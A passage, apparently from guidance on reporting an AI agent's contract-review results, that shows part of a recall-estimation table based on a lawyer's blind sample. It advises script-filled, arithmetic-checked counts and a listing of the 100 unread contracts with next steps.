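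| Sampled from the other 962 contracts | 300 | Random draw from the register, without the excluded entries |
| Clauses found in the sample | 4 | Lawyer, without seeing the agent's answers |
| Estimated recall before adding those 4 | 75% (57–88%) | Calculated from the sample |

A script should fill in the counts and stop with an error if they don't add up. Here, 900 + 41 + 29 = 970, and adding the 30 missing and 40 excluded contracts gives 1,040. The agent can write the text around the table, but it shouldn't fill in the numbers from memory.

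The list of unread contracts, with reasons and next steps, belongs directly below the table. In this case, the agent hasn't fully read 100 contracts. At the cheap model's earlier price, reading all 100 would cost about 13 cents, so the company should do that before paying a lawyer to read a sample.
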